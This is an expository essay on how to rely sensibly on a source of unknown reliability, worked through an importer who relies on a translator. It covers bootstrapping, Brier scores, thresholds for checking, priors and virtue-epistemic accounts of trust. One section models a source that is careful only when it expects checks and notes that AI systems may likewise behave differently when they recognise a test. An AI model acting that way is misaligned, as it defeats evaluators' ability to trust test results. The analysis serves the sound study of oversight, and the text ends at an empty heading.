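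### Bootstrapping

The importer might hope to support her assumption by using the translator itself. Suppose she is using the program, and proceeds as follows:

1. The program translates a clause as "the seller bears the loss from breakage".
2. She asks it whether the translation is correct. It answers yes, and she believes it.
3. She records that the program translated this clause correctly.
4. She repeats the procedure with nineteen more clauses and gets the same answer every time.
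5. From a score of twenty out of twenty, she concludes that the program is accurate.

Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone uses a source's own outputs to conclude that the source is reliable. Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000), where a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge indicates. Each time she looks, she notes what the gauge reads and how full the tank is, which she learns only from the gauge, and finds that they agree. After many such successes she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel used the case against the view that a belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. On that view, if the gauge is in fact reliable, Roxanne knows how full the tank is each time, and the rest of her reasoning looks like ordinary induction, yet she has plainly not found out that the gauge works.

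Stewart Cohen showed in "Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge" (2002) that the trouble extends to any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before one knows that the source is reliable. This includes the view that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason not to. If that view gives the importer knowledge of each clause, it is not obvious why she could not infer from the clauses together that her source is reliable.

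One diagnosis is that the reasoning fails at step 2. If the importer must know that the program is reliable before she can learn anything from it, she never learns that the first clause is right and has nothing to record. Applied to every source, this requirement leads to scepticism, because nobody could check their first source without already having another. James Van Cleve argued in "Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?" (2003) that we must either allow easy knowledge of this kind or accept scepticism. Wright tries to avoid this choice. On his view, a person needs some prior warrant for the reliability of her senses, but it can be an entitlement. The importer can accept the requirement for translation programs without becoming a sceptic, since she can check their accuracy in other ways.

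Another diagnosis is that step 5 fails. Even if she knew that each clause was right, she gathered her results in a way that could never have counted against the program. Michael Titelbaum (2010) called this a "no-lose investigation". As with agreement between experts, the confirmations multiply her odds that the program is accurate only by the ratio of their probability if it is accurate to their probability if it is not.

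If the program always stands by what it wrote, both chances are 1 and the odds do not change. She could ask about a thousand clauses without learning anything about its accuracy.

Real translators sometimes do correct themselves. Suppose that an accurate program translates 99 per cent of clauses correctly and an inaccurate one 80 per cent, and that either will flag half of its errors when asked to check. The accurate program then confirms 99.5 per cent of its translations and the inaccurate one 90 per cent. If the results for different clauses are independent, twenty confirmations in a row multiply the odds that the program is accurate by (0.995 ÷ 0.9)²⁰, or about 7.4. So asking a translator to check its own work can provide some evidence of its accuracy. But the importer needs some reason to think that the program flags half its errors, and she cannot get that by asking it.

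The diagnosis at step 5 is more useful to her because it applies whether or not a hearer needs prior evidence about a speaker, and she can learn from it what to look for in a test. Wright reaches a similar limit from his own theory. A zoo visitor sees what look like zebras, believes that they are zebras, and infers that they are not disguised mules. Wright now allows that the animals' appearance is some evidence for this conclusion, but it cannot make the visitor more confident of it than she reasonably was before she looked, since disguised mules would look the same.

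William Alston had described the general pattern in "Epistemic Circularity" (1986). The importer's argument is epistemically circular, because she can be justified in believing its premises only by relying on the source whose reliability she is trying to establish. It is not logically circular, because its conclusion, that the program is accurate, is not among the premises she takes from her records. Alston held that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. If sense perception is in fact reliable, and people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first showing that it is, they can use those beliefs to argue that perception is reliable.

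But he also recognised that someone who gazes into a crystal ball could use the same argument to compile an equally impressive record. The argument therefore can't help a person decide whether to rely on the source. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), Alston found that the otherwise promising arguments for trusting the senses were circular in this way. He fell back on the claim that it is practically rational to continue with firmly established ways of forming beliefs. Nobody can check perception without relying on it, but the importer's reasoning is circular only because she doesn't read the language, and one bilingual reader whom she has reason to trust could give her an independent check.

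### Accepting without believing

Until she finds such a reader, she may have neither good evidence that the translator is accurate nor an entitlement to assume it. She still has to decide whether to sign. Wright describes a person who needs to measure a table and has only one tape measure, which may be wrongly marked. It would be irrational for him to believe its results on the grounds that he has no other, but he may still adopt them as a working assumption.

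L. Jonathan Cohen (not Stewart Cohen) developed the distinction behind this in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one considers it. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can decide to accept something but cannot simply decide to believe it. For the purposes of a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, whatever she feels about it. Acceptance also commits a person to the consequences of what she accepts. If the importer accepts that the manufacturer bears all loss from breakage, and cracked glaze is a form of breakage, she must also use the premise that he bears the loss from cracked glaze. Someone who merely believes the general claim may never have drawn that consequence.

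Michael Bratman, in "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (1992), stressed that what a person reasonably accepts can change with her purpose, while what she reasonably believes does not. In one of his examples, someone planning a building project has only a range of estimates from each contractor. To make sure he can afford it, he assumes that every cost will be at the top of its range. If he were betting on the total, he would use a different figure. In another example, a man is equally confident that his chair and his tall ladder are sound. He takes the chair's soundness for granted but not the ladder's, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse. The importer can likewise rely on a translation for a small order but not for a large one.

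Refusing to accept a claim is easily confused with accepting that it is false. In an example of Stephen Schiffer's that Wright discusses, an airline passenger takes out free accident insurance. She isn't assuming that the plane will crash, or she would not board it. Similarly, an importer who insures her tiles against breakage isn't assuming that the translator got the clause wrong.

Jenkins's objection has no force against acceptance of this kind, which is meant to be only practical. But such acceptance gives the importer no reason to think that the clause is true. If her insurer asks who bears the loss from breakage, she can honestly say only that the translation assigns it to the manufacturer. She also has to remember which of her premises she has only accepted. If she signs a trial order relying on a translation and later records that translation as one the translator got right, she is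 bootstrapping again.

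## How can reliance be calibrated when reliability is unknown?

Suppose the importer does find a bilingual reader she has reason to trust. He charges €4 to compare a translated passage with the original, and he never misses a mistake. She receives hundreds of passages a year and would rather not pay to have them all checked, so she has to decide which to send him. To decide, she has to estimate how likely the translator is to be wrong, and she needs a way to tell whether her estimates are good.

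### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence is calibrated if the claims she holds with a given degree of confidence turn out to be true that often. If the importer is 80 per cent sure of each of a hundred clauses, about eighty should be right. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) expresses this as E[Y|X] = X, which means that the average outcome is X when the prediction is X. Calibrated confidence is only part of calibrated reliance, which also depends on the stakes.

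Calibrated confidence can still be nearly useless. Suppose the translator gets every clause right in ordinary sales contracts but only 60 per cent right in marine insurance policies, and the importer receives equal numbers of clauses from each. He is then right 80 per cent of the time overall. If she is 80 per cent confident in every clause, she is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which clauses are more likely to be wrong. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give different degrees of confidence to cases that differ in how likely they are to be right.

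The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is sensitive to both. For each claim, one takes the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. With a flat confidence of 0.8, the importer can expect

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

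If she tells the two kinds of contract apart, she will be certain of the sales clauses and 60 per cent confident in the insurance clauses. She scores 0 on the sales clauses and 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 on the insurance clauses, so her average over both kinds is 0.12.

A forecaster cannot improve her expected Brier score, where lower is better, by misstating her confidence. If a claim has probability p of being true and she states x, her expected score is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when x equals p. Brier remarked that his score could not be "gamed", according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), and later researchers explained why this holds for a whole family of scores.

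*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the expected score into a part due to miscalibration, a part due to treating different cases alike, and a part that nobody with the same information could remove. For the flat 0.8, these are 0, 0.04 and 0.12. The 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 by which her confidence misses the true rate for each kind of contract. Her estimates are already right on average, so raising or lowering them all together would not help. To improve her score, she has to notice that insurance policies are different. The 0.12 is irreducible only for someone who knows no more than the kind of contract, and someone who can read the language could do better.

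### When to rely and when to check

Let p be the probability that a passage contains an error, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check that always catches it. If the importer relies on the passage unchecked, her expected loss is p × L. If she has it checked, she pays c whatever the result. So she should rely on it if

p < c ÷ L

An undetected error in a typical passage costs her €100 and the reader charges €4, so she should rely on the translator when the chance of an error is below 4 per cent.

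Under this rule, discrimination saves her €2 a clause on average. If every clause had a 20 per cent chance of error, she would send them all to the reader and pay €4 a clause. If she knows that all the errors are in the insurance policies, she sends only those, and her average over all the clauses falls to €2. The reader catches every error in both cases.

Few real checks are perfect. If a check catches only a fraction s of errors, she still bears the loss from those it misses, and the threshold rises to c ÷ (s × L). A €4 check that catches half of all errors is worth buying only when the chance of an error is above 8 per cent. A worse check gives her more reason to rely on an unchecked passage because she gets less for her €4.

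If she has no way to check the translation, she can only rely on it or turn down the order. The order earns her a profit G if the translation is right and loses her L if it is wrong, so she should rely on the translation if p is below G ÷ (G + L). With a profit of €25 and a loss of €100, the threshold is 20 per cent.

All of these rules require a value for p, and when a source's reliability is unknown, that is the number she doesn't have.

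### Forty clean passages

The reader checks forty of the translator's passages and finds no errors. The importer wants to know whether she can now skip the checks, assuming future passages will be like these.

One method starts from a prior, the probabilities she assigns to possible error rates before seeing any results. Suppose she uses a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If k of the first n passages contain errors, the probability that the next one does is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With no errors in forty passages, this is 1/42, or about 2.4 per cent. Relying on the translator costs her an expected €2.38 a passage, which is less than €4, so she should rely on him.

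Another method is to find the highest error rate the translator could have without the results being surprising. If his error rate is r, the chance of forty clean passages in a row is (1 − r)⁴⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 7.2 per cent, so that is the 95 per cent upper bound on his error rate. At that rate, relying on him would cost €7.20 a passage, so she should keep paying for checks.

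More results would eventually end the disagreement. The estimate from the uniform prior falls below 4 per cent after 24 clean passages, but the upper bound does not do so until 74. Between those points, the importer can reach either conclusion from the same spotless record by a respectable method.

Both methods use the same forty results, but they handle the remaining uncertainty about the translator's error rate differently. The 2.4 per cent estimate averages over all the error rates he might have, weighted by how probable each is, so it depends on the prior. The 7.2 per cent bound needs no prior, but it is not the probability that the next passage is wrong. If the importer uses it as that probability in the rule, she is acting as if the translator were as bad as he could plausibly be.

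Caution of this kind is not obviously wise. If his true error rate is 7.2 per cent and she relies on him, she loses on average €3.20 more per passage than she would by checking. If he makes no errors and she checks everything, she wastes €4 per passage. Someone who wanted to minimise the largest avoidable loss across that range of error rates would therefore rely on him. The case for checking is stronger if a few errors close together could ruin her, because avoiding ruin would then matter more than the average loss.

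The uniform prior is also less neutral than it looks, because it implies that she expected half of a professional translator's passages to contain an error before she had seen any of his work. This pessimism makes little difference after forty results, but the choice of prior can still change whether she should check. If she had started as if she had already seen one good passage and one bad one, her estimate would now be 2/44, or about 4.5 per cent, and she should check. His references and certificate give her some reason to expect good work, but they do not settle which of these priors to use.

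Some philosophers conclude that the importer should not have to pick a single prior. On the theory of imprecise probabilities, a rational person's opinion may be a set of probability functions. The theory has a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, and a chapter of the same name suggests picturing the set as a group of avatars. If the importer's set runs from the uniform prior to the more suspicious one, her probability of an error runs from 2.4 to 4.5 per cent, a range that includes the 4 per cent threshold.

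This describes her ignorance better than a single number would, but it doesn't determine what she should do. A cautious rule would have her follow the most pessimistic avatar and check. A permissive one would allow any choice that at least one avatar thinks best, so she could check or not.

Adam Elga argued in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010) that no rule for acting on imprecise probabilities is satisfactory. In his example, someone is offered two bets on the same claim, one shortly after the other. The first loses her $10 if the claim is true and wins her $15 if it is false, and the second has these payoffs swapped. Taking both guarantees her $5. If her probability for the claim spans a wide enough range, a permissive rule lets her reject each bet, and a cautious one may require it, so she can miss the guaranteed $5. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in 2014 that Elga's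 assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

A more practical problem for the importer is that she might admit too many priors. If she tries to be completely impartial, she will include some that make the translator's incompetence so probable that forty clean passages hardly change the result. Her probability of an error will then still range from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent, however many results she collects. To learn from the record, she has to exclude some priors, and she needs grounds for doing so, such as how other certified translators have performed.

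### When the source expects the check

So far the importer has assumed that the translator is as careful with other passages as with the forty. But suppose she had told him beforehand that a bilingual colleague would check those forty. He may be careful only when he expects his work to be checked.

Let q be the probability, after the forty checks, that he is a translator of this kind, and suppose that such a translator makes errors in half of the passages he expects nobody to check. The chance of an error in an unchecked passage is then

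p = (1 − q) × 1/42 + q × 1/2

The chance of an error passes 4 per cent when q is about 3.4 per cent, and reaches 4.8 per cent when q is 5 per cent. So even if she accepts the uniform prior, a suspicion to which she gives only one chance in twenty is enough to reverse her decision to rely on him, although he has never been caught in a mistake.

Checking more passages cannot lower q, the probability that the translator is careful only when watched, if the checks are announced. Bayes' rule applies here as it does when two experts agree. Each clean passage multiplies the odds that he is careful only when watched by the ratio of two probabilities, that of a clean passage if he is careful only when watched and that of a clean passage if he is equally careful throughout. These probabilities are the same when he knows he is being checked, so the odds don't change.

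During an announced check, the translator knows he is being watched. If both kinds of translator work equally well when watched, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A clean record can even raise the odds that he is careful only when watched. Suppose that a translator who is equally careful throughout makes an error in 2 per cent of passages, while one who is careful only when watched takes so much care during the check that he makes none. Forty more clean passages would then multiply the odds by (1 ÷ 0.98)⁴⁰, or about 2.2, and raise q from 3 per cent to 6.5 per cent.

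She still learns something about his competence from announced checks. Each clean passage lowers the part of the sum other than q × 1/2, so if q stays at 5 per cent, 62 clean passages in all would bring the chance of an error in an unchecked passage just below 4 per cent. But a clean record on announced checks does not lower q × 1/2. If q is above 8 per cent, that term alone exceeds 4 per cent, and she should keep checking however long the record gets.

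Unannounced checks do lower q, because the two kinds of translator then perform differently. The importer could give the reader some passages that the translator delivered before anyone mentioned checking. A translator who is careful only when watched would get each passage right 50 per cent of the time, and one who is equally careful throughout would do so 98 per cent of the time. Each clean passage therefore roughly halves the odds that he is careful only when watched. If q starts at 10 per cent, two clean passages reduce it to 2.8 per cent, which is low enough for her to rely on him, and five reduce it to 0.4 per cent.

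This works only if he cannot tell which passages she will check. Suppose he recognises four out of five checks, perhaps because she always chooses the clauses about money. If he is careful only when he expects a check, he will pass 90 per cent of the checks, and she will need fourteen clean passages for the same evidence that two gave her before. AI systems raise the same problem if they behave differently when they recognise a test.

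Even unannounced checks on small orders cannot show what he would do if a manufacturer offered him a bribe on a large one. The importer's best protection is to check the large orders themselves. The rule already requires this, because an undetected error in a large order costs far more, which lowers the threshold for checking.

### From appropriate trust to appropriate reliance

Engineers had distinguished several of these ways of going wrong before the current interest in AI. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and described three respects in which trust can match or fail to match what a system can do:

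- Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds them is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability make only a small difference to trust.
- Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions of a system (functional specificity) or changes in its capability over time and between situations (temporal specificity).

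An importer with a confidence of 0.8 in every translated clause has good calibration on average but poor resolution. Her trust has low functional specificity because it does not distinguish insurance policies from sales contracts. It may also have low temporal specificity if she trusts the translator equally whether or not he expects his work to be checked. Like Liebherr and colleagues, Lee and See compare trust with what the system can actually do, not with the user's evidence about it.

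More recent studies mostly measure reliance directly. Ki and colleagues used a definition of appropriate reliance that *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes as common: accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) objected that this does not show whether people evaluated the advice, since someone who agrees with correct advice may have thought of the same answer independently. Schemmer and colleagues therefore asked people to answer before and after seeing the advice, and counted only the cases in which either the first answer or the advice was correct, but not both.

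Suppose the importer hires a trainee who knows the manufacturer's language fairly well. For each of 100 clauses, the trainee decides whether the buyer or the seller bears a loss, then sees a translation program's version of the clause and may change his mind.

| First answer | Program | Final answer | Clauses | Judged by outcome alone | Judged by response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
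| right | right | right | 60 | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | right | right | 12 | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 7 | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 3 | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance |

Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is correct. The trainee did so in 12 of 20 such cases, or 60 per cent. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it is right and the advice is incorrect. The trainee did so in 7 of 10 such cases, or 70 per cent.

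Other common measures describe the same hundred clauses differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final answers that match the system's, which is 85 per cent for the trainee. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which he adopts the system's answer, which is 50 per cent. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. His rate of overreliance also depends on the measure. He ended up agreeing with 13 of the program's 20 mistakes, or 65 per cent, but he gave up a right answer in only 3 of the 10 cases where he was initially right and the program was wrong, or 30 per cent.

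The trainee's final answers are right in 79 cases. He would have got 70 right alone, so the program helped him, but he would have got 80 right by copying its every answer. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. By that definition his reliance is not appropriate, despite his respectable scores.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are informative only together. Someone who switched at random in half of all disagreements would score about 50 per cent on both, and someone who always switched would score 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second. If people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the two scores add up to 100 per cent. A higher total, such as the trainee's 130, suggests that the person can tell right advice from wrong to some extent.

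In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and could revise their answers after seeing AI advice. When the advice came without explanations, they gave up a wrong answer for correct advice 29.6 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a right answer despite incorrect advice 71.9 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance). The researchers took the high second figure to show that people could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that people gave up a right answer for incorrect advice 28.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong answer for correct advice, so they seem to have been reluctant to switch whether or not the advice was correct. With explanations, the gap between the two switching rates grew from 1.5 to about 8 points, which is better evidence that people could tell correct advice from incorrect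 advice.

A single combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. When most advice is correct, people can raise the score just by following advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no evidence that they helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect.

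Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured it by what people did, selected from 729 results in two databases. Ten judged reliance by outcomes alone, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the technology's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of final decisions, which does not show whether people relied on the advice for good reasons. Raees and Papangelis call for standard measures but note that existing ones suit tasks with a fixed right answer and advice that people either accept or reject. Most of the studies examined single interactions, so they could not show how reliance changes as a person gets to know a system.

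Standardising these measures would not make them suitable for the importer. Measuring relative AI reliance requires her to answer first without the program, and she could only guess. The measures also lower her score for errors that nobody in her position could detect. Suppose a source is right 95 per cent of the time, its errors follow no pattern, and she would do much worse alone. If checks are too expensive, she should follow it every time. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for purely random errors and restrict their measure to cases where some errors have a pattern. If applied to her, it would give her a relative self-reliance of zero. *In Search of Verifiability* distinguishes grading reliance by outcome from grading it by strategy, and only the second could give her credit for following the source.

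### Measuring two things as one

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. A typical study varies a system's trustworthiness and records how much people rely on it. Researchers have treated how often users follow a system's predictions as a sign of both concepts.

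It is a mistake to infer how much someone trusts a source from how much she relies on it. An importer can rely on a translator for a small order and pay for a check on a large one without changing her opinion of him, but a researcher who inferred her trust from her reliance would conclude that she trusts him less with the large order. An importer who cannot afford any checks may also rely on a translator she hardly trusts.

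Benk and Sokol also object that trust calibration presupposes an oracle, someone who can say which of the system's outputs are correct. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. It correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the tool was well calibrated about distances, but he had mistakenly treated a decision about safety as a question about distance.

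They connect this with a distinction between small worlds, in which a person can list the possible states and consequences, and large worlds, in which she can't. Statistical decision theory applies to small worlds, so they argue that it cannot rescue trust calibration in general. One reply is that people have to decide in large worlds too, and a calculation can help them even if it leaves something out. For example, the importer does not need an exact value for q. She only needs to know that the decision depends on whether q is above 3.4 per cent. If she is nowhere near that confident in the translator, she should pay for the check.

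But the objection does show how much the calculation depends on which possibilities she lists. She included a translator who is careless when he expects nobody to look, and worked out which checks would expose him. She may never have considered one who translated all forty passages excellently himself and has since begun passing her contracts to a cheaper colleague.

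## Can relying well be a skill?

If people can be skilled at relying on others, as they can at driving or archery, then relying well could be an intellectual virtue on the reliabilist conception. For example, an importer with twenty years in the trade might suspect, without following a formula, that her translator has begun passing contracts to a cheaper colleague, perhaps because his work now arrives overnight.

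### Success through skill

Ernest Sosa, in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), treats a belief as a performance that aims at truth, much as an archer's shot aims at a target. He assesses performances in three ways:

- A shot is accurate if it hits the target.
- It is adroit if it comes from the archer's skill, whether or not it hits.
- It is apt if it hits because of that skill.

A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. The archer shot skilfully, but the arrow hit the target because of the wind rather than her skill. Sosa identifies a basic kind of knowledge with apt belief, so a person who knows something in this sense is right through competence and not by luck.

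A person can be competent without always succeeding. J. Adam Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, notes that a baseball batter needs to hit safely only about 30 per cent of the time, while someone who falls off a bicycle on more than half of his attempts can't ride one. Competence is also relative to certain conditions. Sosa divides it into three parts, using driving as his example. The "seat" is the ability in the driver's brain and body, which she keeps while asleep or drunk. The "shape" is her being awake, sober and alert. The "situation" includes the road surface and the light. If she skids on black ice, she may still have the seat of the competence, because people judge drivers by how they drive on ordinary roads.

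Sources complicate this account. If a cook reads 74 °C off a meat thermometer, her belief is true mainly because somebody made a good thermometer. In "Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial" (2006), which covers both instruments and testimony, Sosa argues that a belief can be apt even when the believer has only part of the competence that explains its truth. He compares the believer to a quarterback in American football whose competence explains his pass, although the resulting touchdown is due more to the competence of the team.

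Jennifer Lackey objected in "Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know" (2007) that a believer can contribute very little to getting the truth. A visitor gets off a train in Chicago, asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower, and receives correct ones. He seems to know the way, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit. The importer likewise deserves little credit for the English wording of a clause. She deserves more for choosing the translator and deciding how much to stake on his work, so any skill she has in relying must be in those two decisions.

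### Trust as a performance

Carter applies Sosa's model to trust. On his account, trust aims at the other person's taking care of things as entrusted, and it succeeds when that person does so. People can trust badly by being naive or cynical about others' intentions and abilities. They can also overlook how much they stand to lose from a betrayal, or how much the other person stands to gain. Someone competent at trusting would trust successfully often enough when in proper shape and properly situated. This means that she is thinking clearly, that nobody has manipulated her into trusting, and that the risk to her and the skill and effort required of the other person are within normal bounds.

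As with archery, someone can trust skilfully and successfully without the skill explaining the success. In Carter's example, Inspector Pazzi is trying to catch an art thief and relies on a museum curator, Dr Fell, who he knows has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be Fell's lover. Fell flips a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi, and it lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi chose his helper competently and got the help he wanted, but he got it through luck rather than competence.

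Pazzi cannot know this. Nor could an importer whose translator tossed a coin to decide whether to take a bribe, because her signed contract would look the same as if the translator had simply refused. She therefore cannot tell from her successes which of them were apt. But the coin toss does not reduce Pazzi's competence, which he would have had even if Fell had betrayed him. So competence is a better candidate for the virtue of relying well than a record of apt successes.

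Carter's *A Telic Theory of Trust* extends the theory to distrust, negligence and trustworthiness. Critics object that the book explains what makes trust good without making clear what trust is, and that its definition covers cases that don't look like trust. For example, Carter ties trust closely to cooperation, but people also cooperate under threat, and on his own view trust is then defective or absent.

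These objections are weaker against Carter's standards for trusting well, which we can separate from his definition and apply to reliance. He says that reliance succeeds if the source does what one depends on it to do, whereas mature trusters also aim to choose well whom to trust. But a careful person has both aims even when she merely relies. A cook who picks a thermometer at random from a drawer of mostly broken ones has chosen badly even if hers happens to work.

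### Skill in an honest town

A high rate of success is weak evidence of skill when most sources are good. Suppose that 95 per cent of the translators in a town are accurate. An importer who hires whoever answers the telephone will succeed 95 per cent of the time. Another importer interviews each applicant, and accepts 90 per cent of the accurate translators and 30 per cent of the inaccurate ones. The share of accurate translators among those she accepts is

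(0.95 × 0.9) ÷ (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3) = 0.983

or about 98 per cent. Her skill gains her only three percentage points, which she would have trouble noticing even if she had every contract checked. In a town where half the translators are inaccurate, the same skill would give her 75 per cent against his 50.

If competence means only that one would succeed often enough in normal conditions, and the honest town is normal, then the importer who hires anybody is competent. Carter would presumably reject this, since he counts naivety as a way of trusting badly. He could reply that the town's honesty explains the successes, rather than anything in the importer. But then a test for competence has to include some bad sources, to see whether the person treats them differently.

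### Knowing one's range

Even someone who trusts aptly may not know the limits of her skill. Carter imagines Mr X, who has read several books on deal-making and overestimates his charm. He trusts Mrs Y with some information in a situation of ordinary risk, and she keeps it to herself. His trust may be apt. But he would just as readily have told her something she could have sold for a fortune with little chance of being caught, and his judgement of people would have been unreliable in that situation. Carter compares him with a basketball player from Sosa's work who scores from just inside his reliable range, but doesn't know where it ends and would readily have shot from further out.

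Sosa calls what is missing "full aptness". A performance is fully apt if it is apt and the performer was guided to it by a competent judgement that it would be apt. Carter calls fully apt trust "convictive". The guidance matters because one can judge competently and then ignore the judgement. In one of Carter's examples, Sherlock Holmes correctly judges that he can safely trust Mrs Hudson with a task but, out of boredom, tosses a coin to decide whether to trust her. He trusts aptly and has assessed the risk well, but the assessment isn't why he trusts her.

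This distinction fits calibrated reliance closely. An importer may choose translators well enough for €2,000 orders but not for €500,000 ones, which attract bribes. The size of the order is like the distance from the basket, and she needs to know roughly at what size her competence ends.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

She may not need to know this to be skilled. Many people can catch a ball without having any view about how reliably they do it. Two well-known thought experiments test whether unrecognised reliability is enough.

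In "Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge" (1980), Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no other evidence about where the President is. BonJour argued that it is irrational for Norman to hold this belief because, from Norman's own point of view, it would be an accident if it were true.

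Keith Lehrer's example, from *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), replaces clairvoyance with a device. A surgeon secretly implants a thermometer and computer in Mr Truetemp's head, and they cause him to have accurate thoughts about the temperature. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts without question and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer held that when Mr Truetemp correctly thinks it is 104 degrees, he does not know it, because he has no idea that such thoughts are reliable.

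Not everyone shares these reactions, and they may be unstable. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008) found that people were more willing to say that a character like Truetemp had knowledge right after reading about a clear case of ignorance, and less willing right after reading about a clear case of knowledge. Sosa's theory can accommodate both reactions. On his view, Norman may have animal knowledge, the basic kind, but lack reflective knowledge, which also requires a competent view of one's own reliability.

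BonJour's example of a bet is the part of his argument most useful for understanding reliance. Suppose Norman also believes that the Attorney General is in Chicago, on ordinary evidence that is good but not conclusive. If he had to stake a very large sum, or his life, on one of the two beliefs, it would be more reasonable to choose the one about the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance is in fact more reliable than the evidence.

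An importer could be in Norman's position if she chooses translators on a hunch after a short telephone call, is right nineteen times in twenty, and has never had a way to find this out. She has a skill. But if a professional association's records show that 85 per cent of the translators on its list are accurate, she has more reason to stake a large order on one of them than on her hunch. If she backs the hunch, her reliance goes beyond what her evidence supports, even if it turns out well. Unrecognised reliability can therefore be enough for a skill in choosing sources but not for calibrated reliance.

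One might reply that her caution could be as unreflective as her hunches. Perhaps large orders make her uneasy, and she asks for more references without any view about her own competence. Hilary Kornblith, a critic of Sosa's distinction, argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that reflecting on one's beliefs often does little to make them more reliable and can merely increase one's confidence. This is a good reason not to equate calibration with introspection. But she still has to be responding to something that bears on the risk, such as the translator's incentives. Otherwise, it is only luck that her unease grows with the size of the order.

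### Judging a skill without seeing its results

A basketball player learns her range by watching shots miss, but an importer who never discovers which translators let her down can't learn the limits of her trust in this way. Convictive trust requires a competent second-order judgement that her trust in a translator would be apt. She therefore seems unable to make that judgement when her evidence doesn't settle whether he is trustworthy.

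She only has to judge that her trust is likely enough to be apt, and she can do that without knowing whether this particular translator is accurate. Suppose bilingual examiners checked the work of 500 translators whom importers had chosen using certificates and references, and found 460 of them accurate. If she chooses in the same way from a similar group, she has good grounds for thinking that her method works about 92 per cent of the time. The examiners' results give her the feedback that she could not collect herself. Whether 92 per cent is reliable enough depends on what she would lose if this translator were inaccurate.

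When nobody has checked sources like hers, she has no findings from others to draw on. The most she can competently conclude is that she cannot tell whether she is within her range of competence. That is still a judgement about her own competence, and she can act on it by refusing to rely, or by relying only where an error would do little harm.

*Trust as performance* (Carter, 2022) helps to explain how refusing to trust can be skilful. It describes distrust as forbearance from trusting that has its own aim. In deliberate distrust, a person aims to trust if and only if trusting would be apt. Suppose the importer turns down a translator about whom she has no useful evidence, and he would have done excellent work. If her aim were only to avoid betrayal, she would have gained nothing by refusing. But if she had hired him, her competence would not have explained her success, so her trust would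 not have been apt. By Carter's standard for deliberate distrust, she was right to refuse. Someone who refuses everybody does not meet that standard, because he also turns down translators he could have trusted aptly.

This gives calibrated reliance a kind of success that does not depend on hidden facts about the source, but an incomplete one. An importer who recognises every case in which she cannot tell whether a source is trustworthy, and forbears from trusting it each time, will buy no tiles from countries whose languages she cannot read. She can use Carter's framework to judge whether a given act of trust would be a good one of its type, but not to decide when an order is worth the risk.

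### Sources made to look reliable

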